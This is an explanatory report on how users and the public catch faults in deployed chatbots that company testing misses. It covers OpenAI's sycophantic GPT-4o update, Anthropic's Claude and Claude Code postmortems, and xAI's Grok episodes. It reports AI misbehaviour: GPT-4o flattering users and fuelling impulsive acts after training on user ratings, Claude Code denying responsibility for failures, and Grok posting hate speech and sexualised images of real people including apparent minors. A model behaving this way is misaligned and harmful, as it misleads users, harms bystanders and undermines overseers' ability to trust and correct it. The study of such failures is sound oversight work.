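# Crowdsourced Public Oversight of Deployed AI Systems and How It Fails

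## What is crowdsourced oversight of AI chatbots, and who does it?

In crowdsourced oversight, people whom an AI system's developer did not hire find and publicise faults in the system after its release. Most of them are users, but some are volunteer fact-checkers or bystanders whom the system affects even though they never use it. The systems discussed here are chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. They answer typed messages with text from a large language model, which is a statistical model trained on huge amounts of writing. Nobody designed this oversight; it arose because chatbots keep reaching the public with faults that their makers' tests did not find, and a user who finds one can tell thousands of strangers within minutes.

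### How faults get past the tests

Before release, a developer tests a chatbot partly by evaluation, running it on a fixed set of tasks or prompts and scoring the answers. This lets the developer compare versions, but an evaluation measures only what somebody thought to include. Red-teaming fills part of that gap. The company picks testers, from its own staff or outside, and asks them to make the system fail in any way they can. It may then give the new version to a small share of real users and compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's. This trial covers ordinary use, but the company sees only the data it chose to collect. Those measurements can look good while the answers get worse, as happened before OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025.

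Many of the problems that testers miss come from uses that nobody foresaw. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts how a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Testers look for the harms they know, and a team without the right backgrounds may not know where to look. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks before release often cannot anticipate harms that emerge over long periods or in one particular setting. For example, a short test will not reveal a dependence that takes months of conversation to develop.

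Testers may also examine a different version of a chatbot from the one the public uses. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, a connection for programmers that lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. The public uses an app, which can add filters and a system prompt, standing instructions from the operator that users usually do not see. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the two routes in 56 conversations of twenty turns each, with a second language model playing a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. Two research assistants scored the replies. With GPT-4o, the API produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, agreement with delusions) as the app, and the app's replies pointed the user to outside help 40 times as often. With the newer GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction,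 so testers cannot apply a fixed correction to API results.

Results also go out of date quickly. A company can swap the model or rewrite the system prompt without telling anyone. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API connection twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a tester who runs 1,000 independent conversations has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of seeing no failures. A service that holds a million conversations a day will produce around a hundred bad ones daily. The public's advantage over any test team comes largely from this difference in the number of conversations.

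### Everyday algorithm auditing

An algorithm audit, as researchers use the term, consists of putting many queries to a system and inferring from its output how it works and whom it may hurt. Experts usually run such audits. Shen and colleagues coined the phrase "everyday algorithm auditing" for what happens when users detect, try to understand and question a system's harmful behaviour in the course of ordinary use. They gathered 15 cases, from search engines, translation tools and hotel ratings among others, and drew from them a sequence of four stages:

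1. **Initiation.** One person, or many people separately, run into something wrong, usually by accident.
2. **Awareness raising.** They tell others, who pass it on and may join in.
3. **Hypothesising and testing.** Users propose explanations and try inputs that would confirm or refute them.
4. **Remediation.** The press reports the fault, someone sues, the company changes the product, or users find their own way round it.

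Real cases loop back, skip stages or stop early. One case that went through every stage began on 18 September 2020, when Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted on Twitter that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. His screenshot showed the two men side by side. Twitter cropped pictures automatically to fit its previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides and got the same result. Another user made a tall picture with the senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell in either order. Somebody suggested that the software might favour McConnell's red tie, so the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Other people varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, or tested pictures of dogs.

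Twitter replied that it had tested the tool for bias before using it. On 1 October it explained that the software predicted which part of a picture would draw the eye, and acknowledged that this could do harm. In May 2021 it removed the automatic crop.

The same software had already drawn a complaint in January 2019, when a user noticed a preview that cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in and nothing changed, so a public complaint about a real fault can evidently stall at the first stage. The people who raised the two complaints had followings of similar size. Shen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the different responses, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but don't settle on one.

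### Who takes part, and through which channels

Ordinary users are the first to notice most faults. Power users, who know the product well or have technical training, are better able to work out what triggers them. Journalists bring complaints to people who would never have seen the original posts, including regulators and the company's management. Volunteer fact-checkers address false statements wherever they appear, rather than faults in the chatbot. The best-known scheme is Community Notes, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write and rate short corrections to posts.

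The channels differ mainly in who can see the complaint. A feedback button under an answer sends a rating only to the company. A public post or a thread on a forum such as Reddit lets strangers compare experiences, and incident databases keep a lasting record, drawn largely from the news. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases of people responding to harm from algorithms. These people also used platforms' own appeal systems, complaints to government agencies, press conferences and private group chats. The paper observes that companies often act only when they face strong evidence and bad publicity, which helps explain why people take their complaints public.

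### How users search and how they divide the work

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 people look for bias in Google's image search, asked them to keep a two-week diary of harmful behaviour in any online system, and then held workshops with some of them. The diaries yielded 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. What people looked for depended heavily on who they were and whom they knew. One participant, who was in a lesbian relationship, searched for weddings, and another, whose partner played video games, searched for "gamer" to see whether women would appear. Participants often judged a result by comparing it with a second search, such as "bad neighborhood" after "good neighborhood".

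Participants' personal experience led them to things the researchers had not anticipated, but it also misled them. Some chose a search because they expected bias, then declared that they had found it on little or no evidence. Two people could run the same search for a beautiful woman and disagree about whether the results showed any racial variety. Only 77 of the 160 reports described the problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm, although the researchers had encouraged people to send in doubtful cases. Group discussion in the workshops helped, as participants began asking for missing facts, such as whether the person reporting had personalised advertising switched on. They also wanted reporting to be easy. One asked, "Who do I write to, to make this complaint?"

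*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) provides the fullest evidence on the division of labour. It analyses 17,984 tweets about four cases: Twitter's image-cropping algorithm; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed the insulting labels an image classifier gave to people's photographs; Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old European paintings and turned people of colour white; and the Apple Card, a credit card that users accused of giving women lower limits than their husbands. The researchers coded 1,800 tweets by the part each played, then trained a classifier to sort the rest.

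| Part played by the tweet | Twitter crop | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: why does it do this? | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence: a test result or testimony | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification: links, tags, news articles | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Context: the wider social or technical issue | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
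| Escalation: anger, jokes, dismay | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

Across the four cases, 86 to 94 per cent of participants posted only once. The people who wrote the most were seldom those whose posts spread furthest. In three of the cases, only one account was in the top ten for both. Discussion was scattered over hundreds or thousands of separate threads, so one user could easily repeat a test without knowing that another had already done it.

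Li and colleagues argue that a single angry tweet is worthwhile because, in bulk, such posts bring in journalists and officials who can force a change. Their figures fit that view but don't prove it, since they cover only four cases on one platform, three of them widely reported. Still, a comparison of two cases suggests that attention did more than evidence to bring about a response. Portrait AI had the largest share of tweets offering evidence (though many users were just showing off their portraits), but it received little press coverage, and the only repair was an apology in the app's description. Hardly any tweets about the Apple Card offered evidence, but several celebrities joined in, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. The regulator eventually found no unlawful discrimination, so the attention was no guide to whether the accusation was right.

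### What chatbots changed

Twitter's image crop was unusually easy to audit. The fault appeared in public, on the site where people were discussing it, and anyone could upload the same picture and get the same preview. Chatbot conversations are normally private. Others learn of a bad answer only if the user posts it, and a screenshot may leave out earlier messages and does not show the system prompt.

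Repeating the test is also harder with chatbots. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that older systems chose from a fixed stock of outputs, which investigators could test reliably, while a personalised chatbot composes each answer afresh, partly at random and partly from the user's history. A stranger who types the same words and gets a harmless reply has therefore not refuted the original report. Cha is making an argument about personalised systems rather than reporting an experiment, and some faults, such as crude factual errors, will still appear for anyone who asks. But the harder cases resemble the Apple Card, where outsiders could not readily run their own tests and the evidence consisted of people's accounts of what had happened to them.

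Those accounts also concern different problems from the older cases, which were mostly about bias. Bias shows up when people compare many outputs. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) sorts the concerns users describe on Reddit into five kinds: the chatbot induces delusions, goes off topic, blames the user for its own limitations, fosters addiction, or provides unsupervised psychological support. Several of these develop over many sessions, and readers may not agree on them even when they have the full text. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two research assistants' turn-by-turn scores for particular behaviours correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

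Users can still notice when others describe the same thing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, no user could see another's conversations, yet Rowe and colleagues found that Reddit posts mourning the older model rose sharply within days. A change that reaches every user at once shows up in many posts, but a failure that depends on one person's history may appear in only one, which nobody can check.

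What have users caught that company testing missed, and how quickly? What do volunteer fact-checkers add? How far can developers and regulators rely on public complaints when some harms draw none, organised or partisan groups can inflate others, and it is unclear who has a duty to record them?

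## What have users caught that company testing missed?

AI companies seldom explain publicly why they missed a fault. Between May 2025 and April 2026 they did so in three postmortems, which are published accounts of what went wrong, why the company missed it and what will change. OpenAI wrote one, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote two. In each case, many users had complained that something was wrong while the company's own tests gave little or no warning.

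### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company did not announce the update because it expected users to notice little difference, but they noticed that the chatbot had begun to flatter them. This behaviour is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, which was more serious than the flattery.

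On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The new version generally did well on evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations concentrated on harm a malicious user might do with the model, which was not the danger here. In a live trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. The only doubts came from staff who spend time talking to each new model before launch, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

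OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Yet none of the tests it used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy. A few employees had evidently sensed the problem, but they had no test score to support their concern. Managers relied on the favourable test results and approved the update, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

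### Feedback buttons and public complaints

A chatbot gets much of its manner from reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and the developer decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

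As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on user ratings, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the existing signals count, training favours the candid answer. If both count equally, training favours the gushing answer, which averages 0.75 to the candid answer's 0.65, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery.

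OpenAI's best guess is that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes only the ratings.

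The model had been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings from users, and it earned them in the live trial. The trial was poorly suited to catching the error because it measured the update partly by those ratings.

Users' ratings helped cause a fault that their public posts exposed. Someone who presses a rating button judges one answer as they read it, and usually gives no reason. Praise is pleasant in a single answer, but it starts to look like a defect when ChatGPT calls ten ideas in a row brilliant, or when a stranger posts a screenshot full of the same compliments. Users can show this pattern in public posts, which others can confirm or dispute. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

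The buttons also draw on a narrow sample. Henley, a developer who has worked with such ratings and found them biased and noisy, says only a single-digit percentage of users press them. People who post complaints are a self-selected group too, so the number of public complaints is no better a guide than the number of button presses. It's also hard to tell how much the public posts contributed to the rollback, because OpenAI was watching usage, internal signals and user feedback that weekend and does not separate their effects.

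### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

In August 2025, some Claude users began saying that its answers were getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that by the end of the month developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, many of them showing poor code or self-contradictory answers. Some people suspected that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly changed it.

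Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied this, and traced the trouble to three bugs in the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers. From 5 August, one of these bugs sent some requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to that model. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent were affected. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

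The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August and affected how the system picks each word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then draws one from among the most likely. A faulty setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. Separately, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause. The bug then came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

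Before releasing a change, Anthropic uses benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small share of traffic. These checks missed the problems users were describing. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users watching the model work can see those mistakes, but a test that scores only the final result will pass the model if it recovers.

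The fault was also small enough for an evaluation to miss. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an evaluation of 1,000 questions run on the live service would include about eight affected requests. Even if all eight answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by less than a percentage point, which is less than scores on a test of that size commonly vary by chance. But a programmer whose requests kept going to the wrong server could get bad answers all afternoon, which the average would not show. Anthropic's remedies included running quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where routing errors can show up.

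When Anthropic did investigate, its own privacy rules slowed it down. They restrict when engineers may look at people's conversations with Claude, particularly conversations the user has not submitted as feedback. A Reddit post might describe a bad answer precisely and still not give engineers the exchange they needed to reproduce it. Feedback submitted through the product could give them that exchange, and in the postmortem Anthropic asked users to keep pressing thumbs-down or to use the bug-report command in Claude Code. Anthropic wanted the ratings to help it find individual conversations to examine, whereas OpenAI had got into trouble by training its model to get higher ratings.

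The complaints were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic noticed but did not immediately connect the increase with the traffic change made that day. It had no reliable way to match the symptoms users reported to the changes it had made.

User reports were more useful once engineers had a known bug to compare them with. Anthropic first saw the word-picking bug in a small model, Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It then noticed that users' complaints about another model, Opus 3, fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for "detailed community reports that helped us identify and isolate these bugs".

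Not everyone agreed that better evaluations were the answer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks that each test one piece of code. He was judging from the snippets Anthropic had published. If he was right, Anthropic could have caught at least one of these bugs with ordinary engineering, and users were doing some of its testing. Anthropic did add a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

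### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later users caught another problem, this time in Claude Code, which lets Claude read, edit and run the files on a programmer's computer. Complaints began in early March 2026. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced them to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | What internal testing had found | Reversed or fixed |
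|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits; the screen could seem frozen | Weaker work for anyone who kept the default | Slightly weaker results, much less delay | 7 April |
| 26 March: removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Quicker and cheaper to resume | A bug repeated the removal at every turn | No fault | 10 April |
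| 16 April: a length limit in the system prompt | Less wordy output | Worse code | No loss over several weeks | 20 April |

Reasoning effort governs how long the model works through a problem before it acts. Anthropic's tests had shown that lowering it made the model perform worse, but the company thought the time saved was worth it. Users disagreed. The tests had caught the problem, so the complaints corrected the company's judgement about what customers wanted. Anthropic had explained the change in a message inside the product and reminded people that they could turn the setting back up, but most stayed on medium.

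The bug of 26 March is a better example of something tests missed. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in view so that it can see why it made each edit. The tool was supposed to clear the old reasoning once after an hour's pause, but it kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. The company believes the same bug also caused separate complaints that usage allowances ran out too fast.

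The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several layers of automated testing, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It took effect only when someone resumed a session after leaving it idle for an hour, as a programmer might after lunch, so tests that ran without a break could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

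The length limit was a single instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic's first evaluations showed no harm. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the models then in use. The instruction had been live for four days, and users were also complaining about other problems, so they probably did not detect the 3 per cent loss themselves. However, their complaints led to the search that found it.

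Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's daily use reproduced the problems. It credited the discovery of the faults to people who had used the tool's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". Part of its remedy was to have more staff use the exact public version instead of one for testing new features.

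That acknowledgement came late. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said that some changes had been for their benefit. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". On 16 April, a week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) still raised the theory that nothing had declined and people had simply got used to a tool that once seemed magical. When asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post explaining how to change the effort setting. The company had already undone two of the harmful changes by the time the article appeared, and it introduced the length limit that same day.

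### An analysis of 6,852 session files

The most elaborate complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD. On 2 April she reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and log bugs, that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Within days her report had more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from the programmer Ben Vanik's session logs, contains the figures behind her complaint.

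The logs cover 30 January to 1 April 2026 and record 234,760 tool calls. The most telling measure is the number of times Claude read files per edit, since a careful programmer reads the surrounding code first. The ratio was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March and 2.0 over the next two weeks or so. Edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent of all edits. Vanik also wrote a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or deny responsibility for a failure, and it fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March. The report emphasises that the script had never fired before, but Vanik wrote it in response to the behaviour, so the earlier zero may mean only that the script did not yet exist.

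He had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more across many projects in March, so some of the decline could come from harder or less closely supervised tasks. The logs come from one very heavy user, and most of his January files were missing.

The report attributed the drop in quality mainly to Anthropic hiding Claude's reasoning from users, which began in early March and, it said, matched the drop "precisely". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and on Hacker News (as bcherny). He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that Claude, reading logs with no reasoning in them, might not have recognised that it still took place. His reply answers the main claim, but the report also estimated that Claude's reasoning had shortened by about 67 per cent by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. Cherny agreed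 that two other changes could have had an effect. The new model had decided how long to think since 9 February, and the default effort had dropped to medium in early March.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the postmortem did not confirm every claim in the analysis but finds that the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes Anthropic named. The dates fit less well, because Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The other two were the bug of 26 March and the length limit of 16 April. The February change to how long the model thinks and a change in Vanik's own work fit the timing better, but the postmortem lists neither as a cause. Vanik's logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently in his projects, but the logs and Anthropic's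 explanation do not fully confirm each other.

Other outside measurements differ on whether Claude's code got worse. Nolan cites the security firm TrustedSec, whose chief executive said Claude's code quality had fallen 47 per cent, and the testing company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52 per cent of test tasks, hardly worse than the 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Both results can be right, because TrustedSec was tracking its own team's work with Claude, while Veracode was comparing models on set tasks. A fault in the product around the model might have damaged TrustedSec's work without affecting Veracode's results.

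### What made these faults visible

In each case something got worse, and users still remembered the earlier version. Anyone who talked to ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the GPT-4o update and again that Saturday had compared the two versions without meaning to. Programmers could compare more precisely because they used the same instructions on the same project from one week to the next, and the code either ran or didn't. Repeated use mattered because one strange answer from a chatbot proves little, while an assistant that loses track of the conversation every day for a week is hard to dismiss. The number of conversations also made rare faults easier to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the flattering update went out, and Claude had millions.

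The same conditions also cause false alarms. People compare today's answers with their memory of earlier ones, but their expectations rise and they assign harder tasks as their trust grows. Some users will also get several bad answers in a row by chance, and it takes statistics to distinguish that from a real fault. Faults that were there from the start are harder to notice by comparing answers, because users have no better version to remember.

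Users identified symptoms more reliably than causes. In 2025 they suspected throttling, and in 2026 they blamed hidden reasoning or a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied deliberately degrading its models both times. Only the company had the list of changes, so users could not have found the causes on their own and cannot check the denials. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs, and that faster replies were "a convenient excuse".

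Testing could catch all of these faults once somebody knew what to look for. OpenAI added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process, and Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code of 26 March to review, along with the related code it needed for context, the model found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Automatic checks may later catch the kinds of faults that users catch now, but somebody still has to notice each new kind first.

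### Complaints that never led to a postmortem

Three postmortems are not enough to show how often users are right. Companies choose which complaints to investigate and which findings to publish, and they have little reason to write a long report when they find nothing. Three confirmed faults would be an excellent record if users had raised four alarms of this size in the same period but a poor one if they had raised forty, and the postmortems don't include that count.

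The selection can also hide justified complaints. After the Claude Code postmortem, users on Reddit objected that the tool was sending work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs. Another user reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ records both complaints, but the postmortem doesn't resolve either of them.

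In April 2024 users had made much the same complaint about an earlier model, Claude 3, and Anthropic denied it outright. Willison (2024), a developer who blogs about language models, recorded the reply from Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who said that the model was a fixed file, that every server ran identical software, and that the company had not changed the setting that controls randomness. Clinton may well have been right. But the 2025 bugs degraded answers without any change to the model, so a fixed file did not rule out a fault. The denial depended on the servers and their software working as Clinton believed they did, and users had to trust him on that.

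## How fast is the public compared with red-teaming?

The speed of public oversight depends on three intervals: from release to the first public report, from that report to the company's acknowledgement, and from the acknowledgement to a fix. Users can directly shorten only the first. The other two depend on the company and can be long even when the fault is widely known. These delays differed greatly between two episodes involving the same chatbot.

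The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, which Musk also owns. People tag @grok in a post and it replies in public, so strangers can see a bad answer without waiting for a user to share a screenshot.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend of 2025, xAI rewrote part of Grok's system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly.

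xAI made a further change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, or 2 a.m. on 8 July on the US east coast. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that it noticed undesired responses that morning and began investigating at once. Grok went on posting. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed by a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists", and Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it chose Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". News outlets were covering the posts the same day.

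xAI said the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 6 p.m. Eastern time. Around then, Grok's account described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". At about 7 p.m. the account added that xAI was acting to block hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI also publishes its own statements through this account, so readers couldn't easily tell whether the company or the chatbot had written these posts. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI published an apology and explanation late on Friday 11 July.

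xAI said the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Engineers removed lines to see what changed and traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok matched whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

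That account is incomplete. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's complaint about compliance. The weekend's "politically incorrect" line may also have contributed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds, though he spoke before xAI published its findings.

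xAI's statement also leaves unclear whether staff or users saw the fault first. In February, the company had credited users. They had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer said the company reversed it "as soon as it was pointed out by the users". In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter it without review. The July fault came less than two months later.

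### The undressing of people in photographs

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult images on its website, Grok.com. Meanwhile, people on X increasingly replied to photographs with requests such as "@Grok, put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the altered pictures. The requests escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms.

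*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first large study of the problem, appeared on 5 January 2026. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. One AI model sorted the posts and another described the images, and Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post.

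Fifty-three per cent of the images showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Two per cent of all the images, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal or transparent clothing. Grok had also produced Nazi and Islamic State propaganda.

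The study describes only its sample, and the 53 per cent is based on what people were wearing, whether or not they consented, so it includes people who wanted such a picture of themselves. But many of the victims were bystanders who had only posted a photograph. In one thread, a teenager asked Grok to depict her as a ballerina, and other users then told it to put her in a bikini and in sexual poses, which it did each time.

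Copyleaks, an outside company that detects AI-generated material, saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, a conservative estimate according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Copyleaks and Oh used different samples and definitions, so their counts can't show how fast the practice grew. Some of the growth came from publicity. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* found that Grok's total output surged to nearly 600,000 images a day after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

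Regulators responded within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day.

X acted in stages. AI Forensics' timeline lists an "apology" from the Grok account under 28 December, for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. On 3 January, Musk blamed users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Paying customers still had the tool, and the share of the images made by verified users rose from 22 per cent to virtually all. If Oh's hourly rate had held, Grok would have posted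 about 640,000 more such images in the four days between Ofcom's first contact and the first restriction.

On 13 and 14 January, under 10 per cent of images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. On 15 January, X announced measures to stop the @Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The New York Times found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, and AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate sexualised images of people on 20 January.

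Five months later, the problem was smaller but had not gone away. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told Wired the new filters seemed to have reduced how often Grok undressed real people in images. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Musk's company SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros.

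The official cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when last updated on 14 October, with no provisional finding against X. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. While investigating, Ofcom also found that accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography under certain conditions. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately.

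The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved when the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had already filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok.

### Five faults compared

The table compares the two Grok episodes with the flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic's two periods of problems with Claude. If a company took corrective action before making any dated statement, the action counts as the acknowledgement.

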